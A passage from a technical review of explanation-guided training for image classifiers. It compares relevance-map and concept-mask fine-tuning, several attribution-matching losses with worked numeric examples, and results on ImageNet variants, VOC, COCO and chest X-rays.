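| SI-Score, changed object location | 33.3 | 38.6 | +3.6 |
| SI-Score, changed object rotation | 39.1 | 46.2 | +5.2 |
| SI-Score, changed object size | 55.6 | 61.0 | +4.3 |

Automatic masks worked about as well as human ones, with average gains of 6.1 points on ImageNet-A and 5.0 on ObjectNet. Repeating the experiment with three random choices of classes changed the results little.

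Gains were large for photographs with unusual settings and small for sketches, which often have no background. This fits the idea that the models relied less on backgrounds, but the evidence is indirect because none of these test sets isolates the effect of one known shortcut. Performance fell on some classes, including ones for which the surroundings are a useful cue.

The benefit extended to the 500 classes not used in fine-tuning. For ViT-B, accuracy on ImageNet-A rose by 8.1 points both for these classes and for those used in fine-tuning. On ordinary ImageNet images, accuracy stayed at 82.0% for the classes used in fine-tuning but fell from 81.0% to 78.6% for the others.

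Chefer and colleagues also fine-tuned five of the models with the input-gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues. On ViT-B, this penalty raised accuracy to 18.9% on ImageNet-A and 38.1% on ObjectNet, compared with 24.1% and 42.2% for relevance maps. Ordinary ImageNet accuracy was slightly higher with the gradient penalty, at 81.9%.

This comparison changes more than the attribution method. The gradient penalty had no foreground loss and used the true labels instead of the stability term. Chefer and colleagues also had to tune its weights for each model and found it hard to make the background loss converge. Relevance maps still did better on ImageNet-A without the foreground loss (24.1%) or with the true labels (21.5%), so neither difference alone explains the gap. Poor tuning of the gradient penalty could explain part of it.

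### The stability term

The background and foreground losses depend only on the map. A network can produce a map in the shape of the object and still misclassify the image, so a stability term is needed to preserve the predictions. Chefer and colleagues write that accuracy "plummets" without this term, but their measurements show a smaller and less consistent effect. In the table below, DeiT-B is the same size as ViT-B but was trained with a different procedure.

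| Fine-tuning | ViT-B, ImageNet | ViT-B, ImageNet-A | ViT-B, ObjectNet | DeiT-B, ImageNet | DeiT-B, ImageNet-A | DeiT-B, ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5 | 16.0 | 35.1 | 80.8 | 12.9 | 31.4 |
| All three terms | 80.3 | 24.1 | 42.2 | 80.5 | 17.2 | 35.9 |
| Without stability term | 77.8 | 17.9 | 37.6 | 81.0 | 15.5 | 36.1 |
| Without background loss | 81.5 | 19.1 | 39.7 | 81.0 | 13.2 | 33.0 |
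| Without foreground loss | 80.2 | 24.1 | 41.8 | 80.3 | 17.9 | 35.8 |
| True labels in stability term | 81.7 | 21.5 | 40.3 | 80.7 | 17.2 | 35.6 |

Without the term, ViT-B lost 3.7 points on ordinary images and most of its gain on ImageNet-A. DeiT-B lost nothing on ordinary images.

The "stability" term is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives its top class. The term is smallest when p is 1, so it rewards confidence in the current prediction. Despite its name, it does not compare that prediction with the original model's, so if an update changes the top class, the term starts to support the new one. This may happen rarely with learning rates of about one millionth.

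Of the two losses on the map, the background loss contributed more to the gains on ImageNet-A, while the foreground loss made little difference on the test sets in the table. But ViT-B still gained 4.6 points on ObjectNet without the background loss, compared with 7.1 with it. The ablation has no run with the stability term alone, so some of the improvement may come from rewarding confidence rather than from changing the maps.

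### Concept masks

In *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning*, Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein (2026) build on this method but change the mask, the attribution method and the loss. They argue that an outline of the whole object is too coarse, because a bird's beak and wings identify it better than its silhouette. They use the language model GPT-4o-mini to propose visible concepts for each class, and GroundedSAM, which finds image regions from text, to mark them. They keep a concept only if it appears in at least 15% of 30 sample images and overlaps sufficiently with the object. This left 1,852 concepts for 500 classes. The mask for an image is the union of its concept regions.

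These masks may include context outside the object. Elisha and colleagues mention water as a legitimate cue for ducks, but on Waterbirds, a mask that includes water would permit the shortcut that training is supposed to remove.

Their attribution method is AttnLRP, a form of layer-wise relevance propagation. It starts with the class score at the output and distributes it backwards, layer by layer, keeping the total the same. In the simplified rule they print, a token with a relevance of 1 and connections of 0.6 and 0.2 to two earlier tokens passes 0.75 to the first and 0.25 to the second. This rule uses only attention weights, but they describe the full method as covering the MLPs too.

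For a patch score r between 0 and 1, the explanation loss averages −log r inside the mask and −log(1 − r) outside it, with weights of 0.5 and 1.2. The stability term and the 1,500-image procedure are the same as before.

To isolate the effect of the masks, Elisha and colleagues ran their method with object outlines as well. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model and mask | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet | ImageNet-R | SI-Score rotation |
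|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, no guidance | 81.5 | 16.1 | 35.1 | 33.8 | 39.2 |
| ViT-B, object outline | 80.3 | 24.1 | 41.7 | 36.0 | 46.3 |
| ViT-B, concepts | 82.6 | 26.1 | 42.3 | 36.7 | 46.8 |
| DINOv2, no guidance | 83.2 | 17.5 | 36.8 | 35.2 | 40.3 |
| DINOv2, object outline | 82.0 | 25.9 | 43.2 | 37.1 | 47.7 |
| DINOv2, concepts | 83.6 | 27.9 | 43.9 | 38.0 | 48.2 |

Object outlines provide most of the gain on the shifted test sets, and concepts add another 0.3 to 2 points. The difference is clearer on ordinary ImageNet images, where concepts slightly improved accuracy and outlines reduced it. The concept method also beat Chefer and colleagues' method in all nine SI-Score comparisons across three transformers, by 0.1 to 2.3 points.

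Selecting the concepts also helped somewhat. Skipping the selection lowered ViT-B's accuracy on ImageNet-A from 27.9% to 26.0%. Stricter thresholds left only 694 concepts and gave 24.6%. Looser thresholds gave 25.1%, which is surprisingly worse than no selection.

Inconsistencies in the published figures weaken these results. For the concept-guided ViT-B, accuracy on ObjectNet is 54.3% in the main results but 42.3% in the ablations, and accuracy on ImageNet-A ranges from 24.1% to 27.8% across tables. When Elisha and colleagues removed individual loss terms, several ViT-B results matched those of Chefer and colleagues up to the first decimal digit, despite different maps, masks and losses. For example, ImageNet-A accuracy without the stability term is 17.96% in one paper and 17.9% in the other. Elisha and colleagues don't explain these matches, so their ablation is weak independent confirmation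 that the stability and background terms matter.

### Comparing the maps as training targets

Elisha and colleagues also replaced AttnLRP with three other attribution methods when training ViT-B. Among these, gradient-weighted rollout combines attention weights with class gradients, and iterated integrated attributions are related to integrated gradients.

| Attribution method in training | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R |
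|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 25.9 | 43.3 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 26.4 | 46.9 |
| Iterated integrated attributions | 26.9 | 47.6 |
| AttnLRP | 27.8 | 48.5 |

The methods rank in the same order on both test sets. In the main results, the standard deviation for AttnLRP over five random choices of training classes was 0.14 points on ImageNet-A and 0.39 on ImageNet-R, which is less than the gaps between the methods. But the comparison covers a single model, and different attribution methods may need different guidance weights. If the unguided ViT-B is the one that scored 16.1% on ImageNet-A in the ablations, every method raised that score by about 10 points or more, and the choice of method changed the gain by only 2 points.

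Neither Elisha and colleagues nor Chefer and colleagues trained on plain attention weights or rollout. Abnar and Zuidema, Jia and colleagues, and Kibria and Lafond all used rollout to examine models, not to train them. We can't infer how plain rollout would perform from the results for gradient-weighted rollout, because the gradients add information about value vectors and classes that plain rollout lacks. So none of these studies shows how well a penalty on plain rollout would work.

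## How the loss forms differ: squared, L1, cross-entropy, energy, cosine and ranking

An attribution map and an annotation mask usually disagree in many cells, and the explanation loss combines these disagreements into a single number. Its formula determines which disagreements increase the loss most. For example, Chefer and colleagues pushed the scores on the object towards 1, while the loss of Ross and colleagues sets no target for those scores. Rao and colleagues wrote four common losses in one notation, which also covers cosine and ranking losses.

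Let aᵢ be the attribution score of cell i, mᵢ its mask value and N the number of cells. The positive part pᵢ equals aᵢ if the score is positive and 0 otherwise. A hat marks a value divided by the largest absolute value in its map, so âᵢ = aᵢ / max |a| and p̂ᵢ = pᵢ / max p.

### IoU and EPG

Two metrics are common for measuring how well a map agrees with a mask. Intersection over union (IoU), the overlap that Hundal and colleagues measured, is the area shared by the mask and the cells above a threshold, divided by the total area the two cover. The energy-based pointing game (EPG) score needs no threshold. It is the share of positive attribution that lies inside the mask:

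EPG = Σ mᵢpᵢ / Σ pᵢ

Both metrics range from 0 to 1, and higher is better. IoU ignores how large the scores are once they pass the threshold, which Rao and colleagues choose on held-out images. EPG uses the size of every positive score, but a larger mask automatically raises EPG.

IoU combines two kinds of error that *Distance-Aware eXplanation Based Learning* (Hagos, Belton and colleagues, 2023) measures separately. Activation precision is the share of the map's strongest cells that lie on the object, and activation recall is the share of the object that these cells cover. A map whose only bright spot is on a bird's head has perfect precision but low recall.

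IoU is unsuitable as a loss because its threshold removes the gradient. A threshold has the same effect in the published loss of Faruqui and Dubey. EPG changes smoothly with the scores, so gradient descent can optimize it directly.

### The six formulas

- **Squared penalty (RRR\*):** E = Σ (1 − mᵢ) âᵢ². This extends the loss of Ross and colleagues to any attribution method. It is 0 for every map without scores outside the mask.
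- **L1 loss:** E = (1/N) Σ |mᵢ − p̂ᵢ|. It is 0 only if the rescaled map equals the mask.
- **Per-pixel cross-entropy (PPCE):** E = −(1/Σmᵢ) Σ mᵢ log p̂ᵢ. It is 0 if every cell inside the mask has the maximum score.
- **Energy loss:** E = −EPG. Its lowest value is −1, for any map whose positive scores all lie inside the mask.
- **Cosine distance:** E = 1 − Σ mᵢaᵢ / (√Σmᵢ² · √Σaᵢ²). The fraction is the cosine similarity. The distance is 0 if the map is a positive multiple of the mask.
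- **Ranking loss:** E = Σ |aⱼ − aᵢ|, summed over all pairs in which the annotation ranks cell i above cell j but the map ranks j above i. It is 0 if there are no such pairs.

Rao and colleagues credit the L1 loss to two sources. One is *Aligning Eyes between Humans and Deep Neural Network through Interactive Attention Alignment* (2022), which fine-tunes networks on maps that people have corrected. Rao and colleagues proposed the energy loss themselves. Their PPCE formula keeps only the term of the usual cross-entropy that applies inside the mask, while the loss of Elisha and colleagues also includes the term that penalizes scores outside the mask.

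### Three maps for one mask

Suppose an image has four cells and the mask is (1, 1, 1, 0), so the network should not use the last cell. The table compares three possible maps.

| | A = (6, 2, 1, 1) | B = (7, 2, 1, 0) | C = (3, 3, 3, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPG (higher is better) | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Cosine similarity (higher is better) | 0.802 | 0.786 | 0.982 |
| IoU, threshold at 50% of the maximum | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
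| IoU, threshold at 10% of the maximum | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| L1 loss (lower is better) | 0.417 | 0.393 | 0.083 |
| PPCE (lower is better) | 0.963 | 1.066 | 0 |
| RRR\* (lower is better) | 0.028 | 0 | 0.111 |
| Ranking loss (lower is better) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Dividing map A by its maximum gives (1, 0.33, 0.17, 0.17). RRR\* squares the last value to get 0.028. The L1 loss averages the distances to the mask, which are 0, 0.67, 0.83 and 0.17.

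Map B has no attribution outside the mask, so if the scores are exact contributions to the output, its network doesn't use the forbidden cell. Yet PPCE and cosine similarity both give B a worse score than A, because B's attribution is spread less evenly inside the mask.

Map C has the same total as A and the same score of 1 outside the mask, but RRR\* penalizes C four times as much. C's maximum is only 3, so its outside score after rescaling is 0.33, compared with 0.17 for A. PPCE gives C a perfect value because it ignores the last cell.

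IoU favours C at the higher threshold and B at the lower one, so the choice of threshold can reverse a comparison.

### Which losses push attribution to fill the mask

The slopes of each loss show how training would change map A. If a slope is negative, raising the score lowers the loss, so training pushes the score up, and it pushes the score down if the slope is positive. Only the pattern within a row matters, because the guidance weight λ rescales each row.

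| Loss | Cell 1 (score 6) | Cell 2 (score 2) | Cell 3 (score 1) | Cell 4 (score 1, outside) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRR\* | −0.009 | 0 | 0 | +0.056 |
| L1 | +0.014 | −0.042 | −0.042 | +0.042 |
| PPCE | +0.111 | −0.167 | −0.333 | 0 |
| Energy | −0.010 | −0.010 | −0.010 | +0.090 |
| Cosine distance | +0.025 | −0.051 | −0.070 | +0.019 |

L1, PPCE and cosine distance push the strongest cell down and the weaker ones up, so they favour an even map inside the mask. Here, cosine distance pushes harder towards an even map than towards a lower outside score. The energy loss treats all cells inside the mask alike and pushes mainly on the outside cell. RRR\* has zero slope for cells 2 and 3.

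Spreading attribution evenly over the mask can be the wrong goal when the mask is a bounding box. Suppose cell 3 is a corner of the box that shows only background. A good map would then be (7, 3, 0, 0). EPG and RRR\* are perfect for this map, but its cosine similarity is 0.758, lower than for any of the three maps above. PPCE is infinite unless the code adds a small constant inside the logarithm. PPCE also pushes hardest to raise the weakest cells in the mask, and in a box these may well be background.

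An exact outline removes this problem, but the loss is still lower for even maps. A network can reasonably identify a bird by its beak and pay little attention to its belly. Chefer and colleagues gave their foreground loss a low weight to allow for this.

The pressure from L1 depends on the size of the mask, because the loss averages over the whole image. If an attribution map has a single bright cell inside the mask, its loss is about 0.05 when the mask covers 5% of the image and about 0.8 when it covers 80%. PPCE divides by the size of the mask instead, so a small object gets as much pressure as a large one.

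The squared gradient penalty penalized a shortcut spread over 16 inputs only lightly. The energy and L1 losses avoid this because they penalize four outside cells with a score of 1 each as much as one outside cell with a score of 4, if the rest of the map and its maximum stay the same. The Grad-CAM penalty, as Hagos and colleagues write it, also avoids this because it adds up the map's scores in the forbidden region.

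### What dividing by the maximum changes

Multiplying a whole attribution map by 10 changes neither the cosine distance nor any of the four losses that Rao and colleagues compared. A network therefore can't lower these losses by shrinking every gradient, a behavior Heo and colleagues observed with the original penalty.

It also allows a network to lower the loss without reducing the shortcut's score. If the first score in map A rises from 6 to 16, EPG increases from 0.90 to 0.95 and RRR\* falls from 0.028 to 0.004, although the outside cell still contributes 1. This can be a real improvement if the scores are contributions to the output, because the shortcut then has less influence relative to the object and the prediction is more likely to survive when the shortcut reverses.

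RRR\* has a more serious problem when the largest score lies outside the mask, as it probably does in a network that relies mostly on a shortcut. The table shows what happens when training halves the shortcut's score.

| | (1, 1, 1, 6) | (1, 1, 1, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| EPG | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| L1 loss | 0.875 | 0.75 |
| PPCE | 1.79 | 1.10 |
| RRR\* | 1 | 1 |
| Squared penalty without rescaling | 36 | 9 |

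The shortcut's score is the maximum, so it is always 1 after rescaling, and RRR\* does not change. With two outside cells, the loss can even fall as the larger score rises. Scores of 6 and 3 give a loss of 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, but raising the 6 to 12 lowers it to 1.06. An implementation can avoid this by treating the maximum as a constant when computing the update.

PPCE's formula leaves out the last cell, but PPCE still improves in this example because that cell sets the maximum. Rao and colleagues point out that PPCE puts no explicit pressure on spurious features. Once the largest score lies inside the mask, PPCE puts no indirect pressure on them either.

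*VisFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022), which trains networks to answer questions about images, uses a different rescaling. It scales the whole map to length 1, then penalizes the sum of the absolute scores of the unimportant regions. Halving the shortcut's score in the example lowers this penalty from 0.96 to 0.87, so it does not get stuck. The penalty is still higher for C than for A, at 0.189 against 0.154.

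The scale of RRR\* also depends on the number of cells in the map, because RRR\* adds them up. A map with one score per pixel has 50,176 cells for a 224×224 image, and a 7×7 map has 49. For similar scores, RRR\* is therefore about a thousand times larger at the input than at the last layer, and needs a proportionally smaller λ there. L1 doesn't need this correction because it averages over the cells.

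### Negative evidence in the background

L1, PPCE and the energy loss use only positive scores. Like the ReLU in Grad-CAM, this lets a network rely on negative evidence. Suppose a road in the background lowers a network's boat score. An image of a boat on a trailer might have the map (6, 2, 1, −6), where the last cell is the road. If these values are contributions to the boat score, removing the road would triple it from 3 to 9.

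The energy loss gives this map the best possible value because all positive scores lie inside the mask. L1 and PPCE treat the road as if its score were 0. The ranking loss is 0 because the road's score of −6 is lower than every score on the boat. RRR\* squares the signed score and gives a penalty of 1. Cosine distance also penalizes the negative score if the map keeps its signs, since the similarity is 0.59, compared with 0.81 if the road's score were 0. Neither RRR\* nor cosine distance can penalize negative scores in ordinary Grad-CAM, which has already removed them.

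A signed loss can still miss negative evidence if that evidence never appears in training images of the class it counts against. On Waterbirds-100, a network could compute the landbird logit from the bird alone and the waterbird logit as bird evidence minus land evidence. Every waterbird in the training set is on water, so land never appears in a map for the waterbird logit. Landbird images do contain land, but their maps explain the landbird logit, which doesn't depend on it. All the true-class maps can therefore look perfect even though land would lower the waterbird logit for a waterbird on land. A signed map of the difference between the logits would show the land in the landbird images.

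### What cosine losses compare

Cosine similarity is convenient when the two maps have different scales. Three studies use it in explanation losses, but only one compares a network's map with human annotations.

Ying and colleagues use cosine similarity to compare the network's importance scores for detected objects with human importance scores, because the two have different scales. The published formula lacks the minus sign needed for training to increase the similarity. The human scores can take any value from 0 to 1, so the best map is proportional to them and need not be uniform.

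*Good Teachers Explain* (Parchami-Araghi, Böhle and colleagues, 2024) uses the cosine distance in distillation, where a small student network learns to imitate a larger teacher. The student learns to match both the teacher's outputs and the teacher's attribution map for its predicted class. With 50 training images per ImageNet class, adding the map loss to ordinary distillation raised a ResNet-18 student's accuracy from 49.8% to 54.9%. With the full training set, accuracy was 71.8% with or without the map loss. The method needs no annotation masks, but it rewards the student for copying any shortcut in the teacher's maps.

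In *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)*, Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez (2026) train one network to predict the label and another to predict the shortcut, such as the background, and penalize similarity between the two networks' Grad-CAM maps. This requires a shortcut label for each image but no masks. They screened 11 similarity functions, including cosine similarity and negative mean absolute error (MAE), which is the L1 distance with a minus sign.

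Cosine similarity and mean absolute error (MAE) again differ in whether they push a map to fill a region. Suppose that the shortcut network's map is (0, 0, 0, 1). The label maps (1, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 0) both have a cosine similarity of 0 with it, so training that minimizes cosine similarity cannot improve on either. The MAE is 0.5 for the first map and 1 for the second, so training that maximizes MAE continues until the label map fills all the cells that the shortcut map leaves empty. Cosine similarity favours even maps when training maximizes similarity to a mask, but not when it minimizes similarity to a shortcut map.

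On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 87.5% with MAE and 85.7% with cosine similarity. On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits in which gender is a shortcut for hair colour, cosine similarity did better, with 84.1% against 82.6% for MAE. Medina and colleagues suggest that MAE is too strict when label and shortcut occupy the same part of the image, as hair colour and gender do. The idea is plausible, but each figure averages three runs, and the CelebA gap is smaller than the standard deviation of either result.

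The way they sampled the training images mattered much more than the choice of function. When they drew images equally from all groups, worst-group accuracy on the Waterbirds validation images was between 79.7% and 85.7% for all 11 functions. With random sampling, it was between 15.8% and 53.4%.

### Ranking the regions

*Taking a HINT* (Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues, 2019) introduces HINT, a ranking loss for networks that answer questions about images or write captions. Such networks often rely on a question's wording, for example by answering "yellow" whenever it mentions bananas. The human annotations come from an experiment in which people sharpened parts of a blurred image until they could answer a question.

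1. A detector proposes image regions. The human importance of a region is its average annotation value inside, divided by the sum of the averages inside and outside.
2. The network importance of a region is the gradient of the correct answer's score with respect to the region's features, added up over all features.
3. The loss finds every pair of regions that the network ranks in the wrong order and adds up the differences between their network scores.
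4. Training minimizes this loss plus the task loss, to which they give a weight of 10 for question answering. This corresponds to λ = 0.1 in the usual notation.

Selvaraju and colleagues use the order of the importance scores because human scores lie between 0 and 1, while gradients can have any size. The update requires second derivatives, as with the input-gradient penalty.

All three example maps have a ranking loss of 0 because no outside score is higher than an inside score. Map A has a tie between cells 3 and 4, which adds nothing to the loss. If its outside score rises to 3, two pairs are in the wrong order, and the loss is (3 − 2) + (3 − 1) = 3. The formula has no margin, so (6, 2, 1, 0.99) also has a loss of 0, although the background score is almost as high as cell 3's.

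The loss is also 0 if all scores are equal. A network that ignores the image entirely and answers from the question alone has a gradient of 0 for every region, so the HINT loss is 0 even though this is the behaviour HINT is meant to correct. Unlike the rescaled losses, the HINT loss also shrinks when all scores shrink. Whether training produces such a network depends on the task loss and on how much the network uses the image at the start.

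A ranking loss constrains the order among the relevant regions only when the human scores are graded, because a yes-or-no mask ties all the regions inside it. Ying and colleagues describe a relaxed version by Wu and Mooney that only requires important objects to score higher than unimportant ones.

### Reward and penalty

Friedrich and colleagues distinguish losses that penalize wrong reasons from losses that reward right ones. They class the methods of Ross, Schramowski and Rieger as penalties and HINT as a reward. They note that rewarding right reasons doesn't necessarily remove the influence of a shortcut.

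The two-input model from the beginning, with a weight of 0.5 on the stroke and 1.5 on the corner square, shows why. If the square's evidence reverses on a test image, the score is 0.5 − 1.5 = −1, which is wrong. A reward that doubles the stroke's weight raises the score only to −0.5, and the prediction stays wrong until that weight exceeds 1.5. A penalty that removes the square's weight raises the score to 0.5, which is correct. HINT did not improve test accuracy on one of the two decoy datasets of Friedrich and colleagues.

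PPCE only rewards attribution inside the mask, as long as the largest score lies there. RRR\* essentially only penalizes attribution outside the mask, although rescaling adds a slight reward for a high peak inside it. L1, the energy loss and cosine distance do both. The balance within the energy loss changes during training, because its slope for an inside cell is proportional to the attribution outside the mask, and vice versa. At an EPG of 0.2, it pushes each inside cell up four times as hard as it pushes each outside cell down. At 0.9, as in map A, it pushes each outside cell down nine times as hard as it pushes each inside cell up.

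Penalties suit cases where experts know only what is wrong, as Schramowski and colleagues argued, but a penalty on one known shortcut does nothing about others. Ying and colleagues combine a penalty with a cosine reward. On questions about computer-generated scenes, accuracy on shifted test data rose from 36.8% to 41.6% with the reward alone and to 38.9% with the penalty alone.

### Making the penalty depend on distance

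All the losses so far treat a score just outside the object the same as one in a distant corner. Hagos and colleagues argue that, because Grad-CAM maps have blurred edges, the penalty should decrease as the network's focus moves closer to the object.

Their loss needs one mask for the object and another for the shortcut. It measures the distance from the object's centre to each point where the Grad-CAM map overlaps the shortcut, then averages the shortest and longest distances.

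In the test data, however, the distance can hardly vary. A 16×16-pixel square is placed in a corner of a 224×224-pixel photograph. If the object is in the middle, every point of the square is between 136 and 158 pixels from the object's centre. The loss is 147 if the map covers the whole square, about 136 if it covers only the nearest pixel, and zero if there is no overlap. The loss is therefore almost a fixed penalty for any attention to the square. Attention that moves towards the object leaves the shortcut mask instead of gradually reducing the distance.

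The formula also uses only the positions of the overlapping points, not their scores, so as printed it has the same gradient problem as IoU. Hagos and colleagues say the loss also depends on the amount of wrong attention, so their code may weight the points by their scores.

Distances in pixels also grow with the size of the image. For a 4×4 square in the corner of a 28×28 image, the average distance is about 17 pixels. Hagos and colleagues chose weights of 2.7 for the task loss and 0.1 for the explanation loss on the large photographs, then reused them for the small images. The explanation loss would be almost nine times weaker there.

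Hagos and colleagues report an accuracy of 90.4% on a version of Decoy MNIST with pictures of clothing, compared with 89.4% for the input-gradient penalty. The 89.4% matches the figure that Friedrich and colleagues published for their own network, while Hagos and colleagues searched for the best architecture for each dataset. The one-point difference may therefore come from the network rather than the use of distance. To test whether using distance helps, one would keep the network fixed, place the same shortcut at different distances from the object, and compare the loss with an otherwise identical one that ignores distance.

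## Losses, methods and layers compared on the same images

Most comparisons of losses or attribution methods also vary the network, the images or the tuning. Rao and colleagues compared four losses, several attribution methods and up to five guidance layers by training on the same photographs.

The images come from two collections of everyday scenes. PASCAL VOC 2007 has 2,501 training images and 20 classes, such as cat, bicycle and person. MS COCO 2014 has about 74,000 training images and 80 classes. One image can show objects of several classes, so the network makes a separate yes-or-no decision for each class, and F1 again measures how good these decisions are.

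The annotation mask for a class marks everything inside the bounding boxes around its objects. An image of a person on a bicycle has two masks, and comparing both with their attribution maps would take two extra backward passes. To save time, Rao and colleagues pick one class at random each time the image appears in training.

They first fine-tuned networks on VOC or COCO without guidance to get the baselines. They then continued training with the energy, L1, PPCE or RRR\* loss for 50 passes over VOC or 10 over COCO, trying three guidance weights for each loss.

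### B-cos networks

The attribution method depended on the type of network. The ordinary ResNet-50 used input times gradient or Grad-CAM. The X-DNN, the bias-free network of Hesse and colleagues, used integrated gradients. The third network was a B-cos ResNet-50.

An ordinary unit computes the dot product of its weights and its input. A B-cos unit scales its weights to length 1 and, in the usual version, multiplies the dot product by the absolute cosine of the angle between weights and input. For the input (3, 4), two units would respond as follows:

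- The weights (0.6, 0.8) point in the same direction as the input. The dot product is 5 and the cosine is 1, so the output is 5.
- The weights (1, 0) point in a different direction. The dot product is 3 and the cosine is 0.6, so the output is 1.8.

Poorly aligned weights give small outputs, so a B-cos network can reach a high class score only if its weights line up with patterns in the image. For a given image, each cosine is a fixed number, so the second unit acts like a linear unit with weights (0.6, 0). Multiplying these effective weights through all layers gives one weight per input value. Each input value's attribution score is the value times its weight, and these scores add up to the class score.

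These scores hold the cosines fixed, so they can leave out an input's effect on the output through the cosine. For example, the second input of the second unit has an effective weight of 0 and therefore a score of 0, but setting the input to zero would raise the cosine to 1 and the output from 1.8 to 3. A penalty on the score would not discourage this dependence.

### Selecting models by Pareto front

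Guidance usually improves the map at some cost in classification, so no single model is best. Suppose training produces three models with these scores in percent:

| Model | F1 | EPG | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 50 | 30 |
| B | 78 | 70 | 30 |
| C | 77 | 65 | 25 |

One model dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. Model B dominates model C, so there is no reason to choose C. Neither A nor B dominates the other, because A classifies better and B has the better map. The models that no other model dominates form the Pareto front.

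Rao and colleagues computed a front for each combination of loss, attribution method and layer. For each combination, they saved a network after every training pass with each of three values of the guidance weight λ, which gave 150 candidates on VOC. They selected the front on validation images and reported its results on test images. If one loss's front lies above all the others, that loss is the best choice regardless of how someone weighs classification against localization. Comparing fronts also makes the results less dependent on a single value of λ, although a good value may lie outside the three tested.

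### Each loss wins on the metric it resembles

The energy loss gave the best trade-off between EPG and F1 for all three networks, on both datasets, and at both the input and the final layer. It also did so for two other B-cos networks, a DenseNet-121 and a small vision transformer. The L1 loss gave the best trade-off between IoU and F1, with few exceptions. PPCE changed the maps only slightly.

This ranking largely follows from the formulas, since the energy loss is the negative of EPG and a map with an L1 loss of zero has an IoU of 1 at any threshold. The improvement also carries over to new images, often with little drop in F1, which does not follow from the formulas.

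A third metric is less circular because it uses exact object outlines, which exist for part of the VOC test set and which Rao and colleagues did not use in training. It measures the share of positive attribution inside a box that falls on the object itself. The energy loss beat L1 on this metric for every network and at both layers. This fits the earlier calculation that L1 pushes attribution to fill the whole box, including its background.

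Localization scores can also change for reasons unrelated to masks. *How to Probe* (2025) reports that, for classifiers trained on top of pretrained networks, replacing the usual cross-entropy with binary cross-entropy improved localization for most attribution methods on ImageNet. Binary cross-entropy treats each class as a separate decision. Rao and colleagues used binary cross-entropy throughout, so their comparison isn't affected, but the effect makes localization scores hard to compare across papers.

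### Attribution methods and guidance layers

The differences between networks were largest at the input layer. The table gives results on VOC with the energy loss, in percent. For the ordinary network and the X-DNN, it shows the model with the highest EPG.

| Network | Attribution method | EPG | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | Input times gradient | 55.8 | 69.0 |
| X-DNN ResNet-50 | Integrated gradients | 62.3 | 68.9 |
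| B-cos ResNet-50 | B-cos contributions | 71.7 | 79.4 |

The B-cos network had the best map and lost much less F1 than the other two. It was also the only one whose IoU improved noticeably at the input layer. Rao and colleagues suspect that the input maps of the other two networks are too noisy to optimize well. The network changes along with the attribution method, so the table can't separate their effects, and B-cos maps were already better localized before guidance.

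At the final layer, guidance improved both EPG and IoU for all three networks, and the choice of attribution method made little difference. In a ResNet-50, summing input times gradient over the channels at this layer gives the Grad-CAM map before its ReLU. The ReLU doesn't affect the energy, L1 and PPCE losses, because they ignore negative scores. The same holds for integrated gradients in an X-DNN. Rao and colleagues accordingly found very similar results for Grad-CAM and attributed the remaining differences to randomness in training.

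They also guided the networks at three layers in between, whose grids have 56×56, 28×28 and 14×14 cells. The energy loss remained best for EPG and the L1 loss for IoU. The ordinary network and the X-DNN did better when guided at deeper layers, while the B-cos network showed similar trends at every depth.

Guidance at a deeper layer can also improve the map at the input. Rao and colleagues guided B-cos networks using maps from each layer and measured EPG on the input map. Guidance at the 28×28 layer improved EPG about as much as guiding the input map directly, and training was 1.7 times faster. At the 14×14 layer, training was up to twice as fast.

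The better input maps suggest that the B-cos networks did not move much background information into the deep cells inside the box through those cells' receptive fields. But the test uses the same attribution method at both layers, so it would not reveal a dependence that B-cos scores miss.

### Localization and accuracy

Some guided networks also classified better than their baselines. For the X-DNN on VOC, Rao and colleagues found one model that gained 7.2 points in EPG and 1.4 in F1, and another that gained 11.9 points in IoU and 1.4 in F1. But overall, better localization came with lower F1.

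They give two reasons. The test images resemble the training images, so a cue such as a road behind a car works equally well in both. Guidance also discourages the network from using context, which makes the task harder. The VOC and COCO results therefore provide evidence about localization but little about robustness when a shortcut fails. Rao and colleagues tested robustness separately on Waterbirds-100.

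Chest X-rays show a similar gap between the two kinds of improvement. Faruqui and Dubey (2026), in *Learning from the Right Regions*, trained four networks to detect 14 abnormalities in the VinDr-CXR images. For each abnormality present, their loss rescales the Grad-CAM map to the range from 0 to 1, drops scores below 0.5, and penalizes the share of the remaining score that lies outside the boxes for that abnormality. This is close to applying the energy loss to the strongest part of the map. The map keeps the values of the remaining scores, unlike the binary map in their earlier paper, so the loss has a usable gradient.

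The table compares ordinary training with training that uses a guidance weight of 1. The share inside the boxes counts all scores in the map, including those the loss drops. Mean average precision measures how well the network ranks images with an abnormality above images without it; a perfect ranking scores 1.

| Network | Share inside boxes, ordinary | Share inside boxes, guided | Mean average precision, ordinary | Mean average precision, guided |
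|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B1 | 0.140 | 0.625 | 0.635 | 0.669 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.052 | 0.551 | 0.506 | 0.575 |
| ViT-B/32 | 0.060 | 0.403 | 0.539 | 0.535 |
| Swin-B | 0.095 | 0.570 | 0.621 | 0.666 |

Localization improved by a factor of four to eleven, while classification improved moderately for three networks and not at all for ViT-B/32. Faruqui and Dubey trained each configuration only once, so part of the classification gains may be due to chance. They also caution that a better match with the boxes is not direct evidence that the map shows what causes the prediction.

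*Spatial Attention Supervision for Defect Localization* (2026) compares ordinary and mask-guided training for four convolutional networks that detect product defects, each with and without synthetic training images. Mask guidance significantly improved localization on held-out images in four of the eight settings, by 4% to 19% (p = 0.005, 0.008, 0.020 and 0.023), but ConvNeXt-T did not respond to the loss at all. With a Bonferroni correction for eight tests, which requires a p-value below 0.00625, only the gain for EfficientNetB0 with synthetic images would remain significant.

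### Few boxes and loose boxes

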